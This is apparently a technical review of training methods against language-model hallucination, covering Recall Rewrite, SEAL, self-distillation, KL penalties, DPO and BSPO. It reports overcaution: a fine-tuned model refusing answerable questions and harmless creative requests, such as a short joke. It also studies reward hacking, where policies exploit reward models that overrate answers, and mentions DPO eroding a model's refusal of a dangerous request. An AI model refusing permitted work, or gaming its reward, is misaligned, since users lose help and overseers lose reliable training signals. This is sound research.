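Refusing to answer is an improvement when the answer would have been mostly false, and on the biographies it nearly always would have been. For 224 of the 252 people the Recall Rewrite model refused to write about, fewer than 40% of the ordinary fine-tuned model's claims were true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the ordinary model described as a Swedish singer and Eurovision contestant. Of the 252, only the Brazilian president Lula da Silva got a mostly correct biography from the ordinary model. The refusals on WildHalu were less accurate. In 8 of 55 cases the ordinary answer was at least 70% true, including a description of the blood thinner Lovenox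 in which all 21 claims were correct.

### Why self-generated text fell short

FLAME assumes that whatever a base model writes lies within its knowledge. Lin and colleagues reached this idea through a small experiment with Llama 2 7B. When the base model could consult retrieved documents, 55% of the facts in its biographies were correct, compared with 39% when it wrote from memory. But fine-tuning on the more accurate biographies produced a model that scored 35.7%, while fine-tuning on the less accurate ones gave 37.9%, presumably because the more accurate biographies contained facts the base model didn't know.

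But 37.9% is no better than the base model's 39%. From memory, the base model had averaged 14.4 correct and 22.0 wrong facts per biography, so most of what FLAME would treat as known was false. If the base model guesses "born in Leeds", training on its answer reinforces that guess. Self-generated answers also leave out facts that the model knows but didn't write, which a human answer might have included.

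The method worked for Lin and colleagues at 70 billion parameters. Compared with training on human answers, its supervised stage raised accuracy on biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. Errors fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while correct facts fell by about one. With examples in the prompt, this larger base model wrote slightly more correct facts than wrong ones, so its text was a somewhat better guide to what it knew. That may be why Becker and colleagues found no benefit with a 4-billion-parameter model, but the experiments also used different data and base models.

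Checking the self-generated claims helps. Evidence Rewrite reached 42.3% on biographies, compared with FLAME's 34.0%, although it reached only 37.8% without the step that expands the answer. However, the check only tests whether a claim is true, so it can't separate what the model knows from lucky guesses. If a base model guesses a birthday correctly, the guess matches Wikipedia and becomes a training answer.

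### Comparison with later training stages

The training stages that follow supervised fine-tuning may fix some of the same errors. Becker and colleagues tested this with OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published a version of the model after each stage. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

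| OLMo 3 7B version | WildHalu supported claims | Biography refusals | Biography supported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official, supervised | 6,939 (77.9%) | 9 | 4,638 (30.7%) |
| Official, after DPO | 7,566 (76.6%) | 200 | 5,230 (45.7%) |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 7,235 (78.5%) | 229 | 4,860 (51.8%) |
| Human answers, unchanged | 7,830 (77.9%) | 3 | 5,347 (37.3%) |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,730 (82.7%) | 120 | 3,730 (47.3%) |

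Recall Rewrite is more accurate than every official version on WildHalu. On the biographies, the final official version is more accurate and makes more true claims, even though it refuses almost twice as often. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen 3 4B also beats all five fine-tuned versions on both tests, with 60.5% of claims supported in biographies and 6,100 true claims. Its results show that a model of this size can be more accurate without making fewer true claims. Its training data are larger and not public, so the cause of the difference can't be identified from this comparison. Data volume alone doesn't explain it, because supervised fine-tuning on the much larger Tülu 3 collection gave only 34.4% on biographies. Whether Recall Rewrite would still help a model that then goes through the later stages is untested.

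### Refusing questions the model could answer

UnknownBench tests refusals directly. Half of its questions are answerable, and the other half contain a false premise, an invented concept, or an invented noun in place of a real one. Precision is the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses. The last column shows how many answerable questions the model refuses, which follows from precision and recall. Each cell gives the result for ordinary fine-tuning first and Recall Rewrite second.

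| Type of unanswerable question | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False premise | 83%, 74% | 57%, 64% | 12%, 23% |
| Invented concept | 79%, 71% | 44%, 66% | 12%, 27% |
| Invented noun | 68%, 63% | 51%, 79% | 24%, 47% |

Recall Rewrite refuses more unanswerable questions, but it also refuses about twice as many answerable ones, including nearly half of those in the last group. Becker and colleagues emphasize F1, which combines precision and recall, and Recall Rewrite has the higher F1 in all three groups. Its plain accuracy is two to four points higher on the invented concepts and nouns but about two points lower on false premises.

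General abilities changed little. The average score over tests of coding, arithmetic, instruction following and common misconceptions was 68.9 for Recall Rewrite and 69.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. The Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of the 541 instruction-following prompts, and these refusals account for its entire loss on that test. Most were refusals of creative writing requests. For example, when asked for a short joke about someone who works at the tax office, the model replied that it had insufficient information.

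This behavior comes from the training data. GPT-5 mini had turned some jokes and drawings into refusals, along with a logic puzzle about pizza from which the filter had removed no claims. In 114 of the 302 refusals, the filter had removed at most a quarter of the claims that needed knowledge, and more than half of those answers contained code. GPT-5 mini replaced one of them, a correct program for a number sequence, with a refusal because of a disputed claim about where the numbering starts. A rule against refusing when the filter has removed no claims would prevent the clearest mistakes. The refused joke is also consistent with a broader criticism in *KARL* (2026), that supervised refusal training makes models memorize particular refusal patterns instead of learning where their knowledge ends.

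### Rejecting or softening single tokens

Rewriting removes a claim before training starts. Another option is to leave the answer intact and change how strongly the model learns each token. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, add a special reject token to the vocabulary. Their method, SEAL, moves part of the training target to this token whenever the model prefers a different word from the one in the answer. The part it moves is

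α = 0.5 · (1 − p(answer token) / p(model's favorite token))

Suppose the text so far is "The first person to walk on the moon was", and the model gives "Yuri" a probability of 0.5 and "Neil" 0.1. Then α is 0.5 · (1 − 0.2), or 0.4. The model is trained to give "Neil" 60% and the reject token 40%, whereas the target in ordinary training would be 100% for "Neil". A second term in the loss penalizes probability on the reject token when the model's most probable token is already correct. When the model answers, the reject token never appears in the text. The program tracks eight candidate continuations and lowers the scores of those in which the reject token has a high probability.

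SEAL did better than ordinary fine-tuning on six factual benchmarks with each of three models. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy on PopQA rose from 32.3% to 39.0%. In biographies, FActScore rose from 25.0 to 29.8 and the number of correct claims from 13.9 to 17.7, so accuracy didn't come at the expense of coverage. But the base model had scored 33.1 with 29.3 correct claims, so SEAL recovered only part of what fine-tuning had lost. About half of the improvement in FActScore came from the new way of choosing answers. FLAME, one of the baselines, did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning on short questions, scoring 53.9% on TriviaQA against 64.1%.

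The formula measures the model's disagreement with the training answer, which is only loosely related to ignorance of the fact. If a model assigns equal probability to all 365 possible dates for a birthday, the right date is as probable as its top answer, so α is 0 and the model learns the date in full. α can be large even when the model has already learned a fact, if it gives a synonym a higher probability than the wording in the training answer.

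*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) addresses the opposite case, in which the model already assigns the highest probability to the training token but the claim is doubtful. Each sentence in the training answer has a risk score. If a sentence depends on an earlier one with a higher score, it takes that higher score. At tokens that state facts, the method adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), weighted by the risk, where p is the probability of the training token. The penalty lowers p, but it applies only if the training token would remain the most likely afterwards. For example, with a risk of 0.4, a training token at 0.9 would drop to 0.54 and another token at 0.05 would rise to 0.23. The penalty applies here because the training token would still be the most likely.

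The average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen 3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen 3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, with no loss in average general ability. The gain for Qwen 3 4B is too small to mean much, since a weaker or stronger penalty gave averages between 73.7 and 74.1. The tests are also a poor measure of confabulation. Two supplied five retrieved passages with each question, and the third measured whether a text agreed with a given source, so none required the model to answer from memory. PRISM's risk scores measure how well a claim is supported, not whether the particular base model knows it.

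### Dependence on the teacher model

Recall Rewrite uses a stronger model, GPT-5 mini, to test claims and edit answers, and its mistakes change what the smaller model learns. To test the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, GPT-5 mini wrote questions that all asked for both the city and the year. The base model gave the right year nine times out of ten but named the wrong city in three answers, so the filter deleted the claim. It kept a nearly identical claim about the capital moving from Kraków to Warsaw. Of the 8,199 claims removed, 19% had no contradicting answers, and 5% had at least six supporting answers out of ten. Editing also sometimes made answers worse, as when GPT-5 mini rewrote working Rust code in a different style.

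The teacher model's work cost about $44 for the 3,468 prompts. At that rate, a million prompts would cost about $12,700, and the base model would also have to answer roughly 115 million short questions. *KARL* notes that developers must repeat the probing for every new model, because each has learned different facts. Recall Rewrite can reuse its claims and questions, which accounted for two thirds of the cost, because they don't depend on the base model. Only the answers, judgments and final edits have to be redone. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also samples repeated answers for each training example, but uses the resulting score to adjust how strongly the model learns from that example. This avoids a strict division into known and unknown claims, but still requires probing each new base model.

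## Does keeping the model close to its earlier self help?

A divergence penalty requires only a frozen copy of the base model to measure distance from, so there is no need to test which facts the base model has learned. In language-model training, the penalty works well at keeping the model from losing facts it learned before fine-tuning. It does little to prevent guesses on questions where the frozen copy would already have guessed.

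### Self-distillation

The clearest evidence comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, in which Kaplan and colleagues also tested a remedy for interference between similar facts. They call it self-distillation. They train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question-and-answer format, and freeze a copy of the result as the teacher. The model itself, now the student, continues training on the study's usual mix of known and unknown facts with the loss

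L = −log p(training answer) + λ · τ² · KL(teacher, student)

The KL divergence is an average over every token of the training text. It is computed after both models' scores are divided by a temperature τ of 0.5, which makes both distributions more peaked. λ is set to 1.

The two terms conflict when the fact is new. Suppose the teacher gives a 60% probability that the invented city of Bergadena is in Italy, 35% that it is in Spain and 5% that it is in Greece, and the training answer is Greece. Ignoring the temperature, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and the training answer, at 52.5% for Greece, 30% for Italy and 17.5% for Spain. The student has learned the fact, because Greece is now its most probable answer, but ordinary training would have kept pushing Greece toward 100%. Milan never appears in the training data, so the penalty protects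 what the student knows about Milan indirectly, by limiting how hard each new example pushes Greece up and Italy down.

The table shows final accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy on the held-out known facts had peaked at about 93%.

| Training method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
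| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 78.2% | 94.1% |
| Penalty on distance between weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Known facts only | 95.8% | none in training |

Self-distillation cut forgetting from about 15 points to about 2, and the student still learned nearly all the new facts. In the two larger models, self-distillation kept accuracy at about 95%, roughly ten points above ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit was larger for facts that the base model got right only sometimes. In the small model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on these facts from 64% to 43%, while self-distillation reduced it only to 58%. On WeaklyKnown facts, self-distillation did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

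The results depend on which earlier version of the model serves as the teacher. When Kaplan and colleagues used the untouched base model, the student learned new facts more slowly and did worst on held-out facts, perhaps because the penalty also hindered learning of the question-and-answer format. Among teachers frozen after the first epoch, later ones did worse. A larger λ reduced forgetting but slowed the learning of new facts.

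The penalty only needs to protect the relative probabilities of the few plausible answers. In a test with 10,000 invented places, applying it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary, kept forgetting to about 3 points, as low as with the full penalty. Applying it to 76 random tokens instead resulted in about 10 points of forgetting, the same as with no penalty.

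### Freezing layers and penalizing weights

Freezing part of the model is simpler. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers and froze the feed-forward layers, where models store much of their factual knowledge, the model learned the format but almost none of the new facts. In further tests with other parts frozen, models that learned more new facts were generally less accurate on old ones. Freezing therefore suits a developer who wants to teach a style of answering but no new facts. The choice of what to freeze may need adjusting for each model. For the two larger models, Kaplan and colleagues report in an appendix that training the whole attention block was not restrictive enough, while training a single matrix within it was.

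Methods that limit changes to the weights did much worse. One penalized the squared distance from the weights of an earlier snapshot. Elastic weight consolidation also does this, but with a larger penalty on weights estimated to be more important for earlier data. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. None of these methods kept more than 83.4% of the held-out facts when the model fully learned the new ones. A stronger version of elastic weight consolidation kept 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

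This is because the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on answers. A small change to features that Milan shares with Bergadena can change the model's answer about Milan's country, while a large change elsewhere can leave that answer unchanged. The KL divergence directly measures changes in the answer probabilities, which is where interference causes errors. The drift in the model's internal representations of the held-out places fits this account. It was about 11% in ordinary fine-tuning on name-like places and about 5% with self-distillation. It was also about 5% in ordinary fine-tuning on random identifiers, which cause little interference.

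Both remedies also worked in fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions. The preference score is how often a larger Llama model chose the fine-tuned model's answer over the dataset's, with ties counting as half.

| Training on Alpaca | Preference score | Accuracy on known facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
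| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The accuracy gap between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning is 13 of 229 questions. The preference scores come from 200 instructions, and the same base model scored between 37.8% and 39.8% in repeated evaluations, so self-distillation's two-point lead may be noise. The safer conclusion is that preserving the facts did not make the answers worse. All these results measure forgetting, not guessing about things the model never learned.

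### The two directions of the KL divergence

Self-distillation protects existing answers because it uses KL(teacher, student), which grows when the student stops giving answers that the teacher gives. Reinforcement learning normally uses KL(student, reference), estimated from the student's own outputs. This term grows when the student gives answers that the reference model would rarely give, so it discourages new answers.

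Neither direction favors admitting a lack of knowledge. In the earlier example of the obscure birthday, the reference model spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over the dates and gives 0.1% to "I don't know".

| Student's behavior | KL(reference, student) | KL(student, reference) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses exactly as the reference does | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" half the time, otherwise the same guesses | 0.69 | 2.76 |
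| Always "I don't know" | infinite | 6.9 |

In both columns, abstaining always carries a penalty and guessing carries none, so only the training answers or the reward can move the model toward abstaining.

A reward can teach the model to say "I don't know" if the penalty is weak enough. Suppose "I don't know" earns 1, a correct date earns 1 and a wrong date earns 0. A model that can't tell the dates apart earns 1/365 on average by guessing. With a KL(student, reference) penalty of strength 0.5, the best policy says "I don't know" less than 1% of the time, compared with about 96% at a strength of 0.1.

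Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a similar reward, which is 1 if a check against retrieved web pages finds no contradiction in the answer and 0 otherwise. Their penalty strength for Qwen 3 8B was 0.001. On short factual questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and accuracy held up when the prompt asked for a best guess. Chen and colleagues intend the penalty to preserve the correct answers the model already gives. The reward makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for the abstentions the model occasionally produced before.

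Whether keeping the model close to its earlier self helps depends on whether it already abstains sometimes. If it says "I don't know" once in a thousand answers, fewer than 1% of eight-answer batches will contain an abstention, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the main reason rewarding abstention failed on open-ended questions, although it worked on multiple-choice ones.

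Reinforcement learning can also strengthen falsehoods that the model already produces. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models on factual questions, rewarding only the final answer. They then looked at false statements in the reasoning that led to correct answers. In multiple-choice tests, the models chose these statements 4.83 points more often after training on them, compared with 0.17 points for false statements on questions left out of training. The models also became less likely to abstain. The main runs had no KL penalty, but one would have little effect on such statements, because a model that has changed little from its reference mostly produces text to which the reference also assigns high probability.

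### Preferred answers that the reference would hardly ever give

DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, has the KL(student, reference) penalty built into its loss. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that this penalty makes DPO nearly useless for teaching answers the reference model would hardly ever give. They study models that describe images, and they use "hallucination" to mean text that doesn't match the image.

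For each pair of answers, DPO tries to increase the margin

m = β · [log(π(better) / π_ref(better)) − log(π(worse) / π_ref(worse))]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference and β is the penalty strength. The size of each update is proportional to 1 / (1 + exp(m)), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. The margin depends on how much the better answer's probability has risen, and takes no account of how low it still is.

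Suppose the better answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 5%, and β is 0.1, as in the paper. If training raises each token to 8% and the worse answer's probability stays the same, the margin reaches 4.7 and the update factor drops from 0.5 to 0.009. The model still has practically no chance of writing the better answer. If each token had started at 50%, the same proportional rise would have brought it to 80%, and the answer would be close to what the model writes by default.

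Yang and colleagues say that the model can "never" learn an answer whose reference probability is close to zero. That is strictly true only if the probability is exactly zero, which it never is in a language model, but their measurements support the weaker claim that the model barely learns such answers in practice. On 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily corrected, ordinary DPO left the average token probabilities almost unchanged.

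Yang and colleagues' method, OPA-DPO, adds a step before DPO. The model describes a set of images, and GPT-4V corrects the errors with as few changes as possible. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected descriptions and the dataset's own answers then makes such answers more probable. DPO uses the resulting model as both its starting point and its reference. Yang and colleagues call an answer "on-policy" if its reference probability exceeds a small threshold, the same test a support constraint applies. OPA-DPO changes the reference until an answer below the threshold passes, rather than discarding the answer as a support constraint would.

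Two sizes of the LLaVA 1.5 model were tested on AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions. Its coverage score is the share of an image's objects that the description mentions.

| Further training | Hallucination rate, 7B | Coverage, 7B | Hallucination rate, 13B | Coverage, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| DPO step only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
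| Supervised step only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| Both | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

Combining the supervised step with DPO did about twice as well as either step alone. The supervised step also caused most of the change in the model's outputs. In the smaller model, it shifted the output distribution by a KL divergence of 0.276 per token, while DPO shifted it by only 0.025 to 0.039 from whichever reference it started with. Coverage fell only after DPO, and Yang and colleagues observe that the final models avoid uncertain assertions and leave out some details.

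Applying the same recipe to questions answered from memory could backfire. An image contains the evidence for a corrected description, so the model can learn to use the image better. But a corrected birthday may have low probability because the base model never learned the date, and in the experiments on unknown facts, supervised training on such answers caused forgetting and guessing. The recipe makes more sense for abstention. The model needs no new fact to say "I don't know", so a supervised step could make that answer common enough for later training to reinforce.

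DPO could still undo that work. Its loss depends only on the margin between the better and worse answers, so the better answer can become less probable as long as the worse one's probability falls faster. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) review earlier findings of this kind in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. In one case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In another, DPO shifted probability away from refusals, and a Gemma model began to comply with a dangerous request it had refused before. Those cases concern safety, but an abstention in a preference pair could lose probability in the same way.

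### Moving the reference

OPA-DPO replaces the reference once. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when training repeatedly replaces it with the latest policy. The analysis focuses on "coverage", which here means how readily a model produces the best answer, measured by the average number of samples needed to get one.

Coverage can get worse while the average reward rises. Suppose the best answer has a probability of 17% and a reward of 1, a decent answer has a probability of 50% and a reward of 0.9, and 33 bad answers have a probability of 1% each and no reward. The basic policy-gradient method pushes each answer's score by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The average is 0.62, so the decent answer gets a push of 0.14 and the best one only 0.065. Once the probabilities adjust to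 add up to 1, the best answer is slightly less likely than before.

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the initial model needs at most six samples on average to produce the best answer. They prove that the method nevertheless drives that answer's probability down to an exponentially small value before recovering, even though it computes its updates without sampling noise. A KL penalty toward the initial model doesn't prevent this collapse. To permit a near-optimal final policy, the penalty must be so weak that it counteracts the decline noticeably only once the best answer's probability is close to zero.

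Resetting the reference allows a strong penalty at every stage, because each stage only has to make a small improvement on the one before. For simplified policies, Huang and colleagues prove that the number of training steps then grows only polynomially with the required precision, whereas a fixed reference can require exponentially many. The number of steps still depends on how often the initial model gives the best answer, so resets don't remove the difficulty of training a model that almost never says "I don't know".

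Resets also remove a limit on the damage from a wrong reward. If training solves each stage exactly, the policy after t resets is

π(a) ∝ β(a) · exp(t · r(a) / λ)

where β is the initial policy. Ten resets with a penalty strength of 5 therefore lead to the same policy as one fixed reference with a strength of 0.5. In the earlier example with three actions, a strength of 5 keeps the harmful, overrated action C at 0.3%. After ten resets, C reaches 93%. The theory takes the reward as correct, and its one simulation measures reward and coverage. It contains no test of factual accuracy, and if the reward model favors invented biographies, resets give the policy a better route to them.

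*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the distance penalty with a constraint that adapts to each answer. The reference model receives the question and the answer from the model being trained, and either repeats the answer or corrects it with minimal changes. The model being trained learns to imitate the corrected version only if that version earns a higher reward than the original. The constraint therefore has almost no effect on a good answer, even one very different from what the reference model would have written on its own.

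When the researchers tested this constraint on dialogue and programming, reward kept rising, whereas it leveled off with a fixed KL penalty and eventually collapsed with no constraint. They had raised the learning rate until training with the fixed penalty began to collapse, and then tuned the penalty's strength, so the comparison shows how the methods behave under aggressive training. With the constraint, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on four programming benchmarks rose from 25.2% to 33.0%, compared with 29.3% for a strong existing method, but training took 48% longer.

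Ma and colleagues list hallucinations among the faults that a good reference policy should avoid, but they measured dialogue reward and working code, not factual accuracy. Two of their sample dialogues suggest that the refiner can recover a fact the reference model has stored, but has no knowledge beyond that model's own with which to correct an invented one. Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, both the student and the unaided reference model answered the tortoise, and the refiner corrected this to the hare. Asked for a fungus that can live in outer space, the student named a honey mushroom and added that it "has been found in space debris", and the refiner repeated this doubtful claim word for word.

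## Can training stay where the reward model is reliable?

A reward model is most reliable on answers that resemble its training data. Offline reinforcement learning suggests either restricting the policy to similar text or training the reward model to give low scores to claims it cannot judge. Both approaches have reduced the damage from answers that the reward model overrates, but researchers have measured factual accuracy only for the second.

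### Reward over-optimization

When a language model trains against a reward model, its scores usually keep rising throughout training. The real quality of its answers may rise at first but then levels off or falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, or reward hacking. The earlier example with three actions showed the same pattern as the KL penalty weakened. Extrapolation error is a major cause, and it gets worse during training because a growing share of the policy's answers differ from those the reward model learned from.

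Researchers studying over-optimization need to measure the true quality of answers throughout training, but human ratings are too slow and expensive for that, so they usually use a large "gold" reward model instead. They train a smaller "proxy" reward model on the gold model's labels, train the policy against the proxy, and score the policy's answers with the gold model. The gold score still measures preference, so a persuasive falsehood can raise it.

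The most direct remedy is to collect new judgments of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, as in online learning. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this with a gold model. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. The methods below try to make better use of a reward model without new judgments.

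### How BSPO works

Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO) uses a support constraint based on the reward model's training data. This requires an estimate of how likely each token is in those data. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. Dai and colleagues, who developed BSPO, keep both layers and train them together. The loss is the usual preference loss plus 0.01 times the next-token prediction loss on the answers in the data. The resulting network, ScoreLM, gives each answer a score and each token a behavior probability β(a|s). It predicted preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model of the same size and required almost no extra computation.

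BSPO then changes the Bellman equation. For a policy π, the target for the value of token a after text s is

r + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's next tokens), if β(a|s) > 0

Q_min, otherwise

where Q_min = r_min / (1 − γ) is the return from receiving the lowest possible reward at every step forever. An unsupported token always gets this minimum, however high the reward model would score the finished answer. A supported token keeps its ordinary target. In the robot example, the lowest reward is −10 and γ is 0.9, so the jump would get a value of −100 in place of the arbitrary 8.

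A KL penalty can also apply to supported tokens. If the starting model uses a harmless phrase 1% of the time and training raises this to 90%, each use incurs a penalty of λ · log 90, or about 4.5λ. BSPO's rule does not penalize this change as long as the reward data support the phrase.

Exact support would exclude no tokens, so the appendix uses a probability threshold of 0.0001 instead of zero. The program assigns a value of −15 to the text just after any token whose probability is at or below that threshold. Training worked well with thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001. It improved more slowly at 0.001, which may exclude some ordinary tokens, and at 0.0000001, which may admit too many strange ones. Changing the −15 to anything from −10 to −25 made little difference.

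The threshold applies to one token at a time, so it is fairly loose for whole answers. An answer of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, would pass, although ordinary text contains few tokens that rare.

### What the theorems guarantee

Dai and colleagues prove that repeating the modified update leads to the same set of values, whatever the starting estimates. In that set, every unsupported token has the minimum value, and every supported token has a value between the minimum and its ordinary value. A supported token's value can be lower than its ordinary value because the policy may use unsupported tokens later in the answer.

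A policy that always picks the token with the highest value will therefore choose supported tokens. Once it does so everywhere, the values of supported tokens equal their ordinary values. Each further round of training improves the policy until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens. The proofs only require that tokens be divided into two groups, supported and unsupported, so they also hold when the threshold for support is above zero, provided every text has at least one supported continuation.

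"Best" here means best according to the reward model. The theorems assume that its scores are right within the support, and they give no bound on the damage if it overrates a supported answer. They also apply to exact values and a policy that always takes the top token, while the program estimates values with a network and changes the policy in small steps.

### Does support predict the reward model's mistakes?

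The main experiments used a gold model built from Llama 3 8B and trained on 57,000 preference pairs. It relabeled 30,000 examples to train three proxies, with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy started as Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned model.

Dai and colleagues first tested whether a proxy errs more often on answers with unsupported tokens. They collected answers generated during ordinary reinforcement learning and paired each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. They counted an answer as unsupported if it contained even one unsupported token. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported answers and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The figures were 71.56% and 62.25% in a second run, and 74.81% and 59.01% in a third. The gap ranged from about 9 to 18 points.

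Some of this gap may have other causes. A long answer has more chances to include an unsupported token. If each token has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, 22% of 50-token answers contain at least one, compared with 78% of 300-token answers. Ordinary training pushed answers toward the maximum length. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on, so they come disproportionately from the later stages, when the policy has had the most time to find answers that the proxy overrates. Comparing supported and unsupported answers of equal length from the same stage would show how much the unsupported tokens themselves matter.

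Even on supported answers, the proxy disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time. Restricting training to supported answers reduces the proxy's errors but leaves many that training can exploit.

### BSPO's results on preference

BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training with all three proxies and ended higher than any other method's. Most of the other methods over-optimized, and as they did, their average number of unsupported tokens per answer climbed steeply, while BSPO's stayed low. BSPO also kept improving when Dai and colleagues made 15% of the proxy's training labels wrong, and when they repeated the experiment on a smaller dataset.

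They also compared BSPO against KL penalties of several strengths, plotting gold reward by distance from the starting model. With the penalties, gold reward rose reliably only close to that model. With BSPO, it kept rising farther away. This is what one would expect if distance from the starting model is a poor guide to where the proxy is reliable.

However, the KL penalty measures distance from Alpaca 7B, while BSPO measures support in the reward model's training data. BSPO's advantage could therefore come from using a support constraint, a more relevant distribution, or both. A KL penalty measured from ScoreLM's next-token probabilities would help separate these explanations, but Dai and colleagues did not test one. BSPO's published algorithm also keeps the usual KL term in the reward. Dai and colleagues call their comparison with the KL-only method fair, but they do not include this term's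 strength in their list of settings.

A further experiment used a reward model trained directly on the original preference data, and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's answers to the starting model's. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this stage, was run without a KL penalty. The ensemble method trains several reward models and uses their lowest score.

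| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

At the end of training, BSPO's answers beat PPO's 63.1% of the time and the ensemble method's 56.8% of the time. Most of the published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 250 prompts, which would give a margin of error of roughly 6 points. PPO's decline could therefore be chance, but BSPO's lead over the starting model probably isn't. The experiment didn't include a baseline with a KL penalty, so it can't show whether BSPO would beat one when GPT-4o is the judge.

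A well-tuned KL penalty can be hard to outperform. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tuned the penalty strength separately for each model size. Training with the penalty raised the evaluation score from 26.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 52.8% at 3 billion parameters, but only from 12.8% to 16.9% at half a billion.

Later work also used BSPO as a baseline and usually beat it. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from a common training step in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt. The policy then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. A small error in the reward model matters most when it moves an answer to the wrong side of the average. For each answer, they calculate how much the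 reward model's final layer would have to change for that to happen:

Δ = |score − average score| / distance of the answer's features from the average features

The update for that answer is then multiplied by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two answers both score 0.6 above the average and ε is 0.012. If the first answer's features are 10 units from the average, Δ is 0.06 and the answer keeps 80% of its update. If the second's are 40 units away, Δ is 0.015 and it keeps 20%. The method therefore reduces the influence of unusual answers on training without estimating support. On summarization and instruction-following tasks, it had the highest win rate in most settings, as judged by a gold reward model. Like BSPO's own experiments, this comparison measured preference, not factual accuracy.

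### Making the reward model pessimistic

Instead of restricting the policy, developers can lower the scores of doubtful answers. One approach trains several reward models and treats disagreement among them as a sign of doubt. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining the scores all follow from one formula:

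effective reward = −λ · log(average of exp(−r/λ))

Here λ is the strength of the KL penalty, and the average is over the possible scores r. The formula gives the plain average when λ is very large and the lowest score as λ approaches 0. In between, it gives roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2λ. Suppose four reward models score an invented biography at 3, 3, 3 and −1, and all four give 1 to a short answer that admits how little is known.

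| Rule | Invented biography | Short answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 2 | 1 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.5 | 1 |
| Formula with λ = 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Lowest score | −1 | 1 |

Only the plain average favors the invented biography. But if the fourth model also gave it a 3, every rule would favor it. Dai and colleagues object to ensembles for this reason, because models trained on the same data may all overrate the same unfamiliar answers. The four reward models in their ensemble baselines differed only in their random seeds, which makes shared errors likely.

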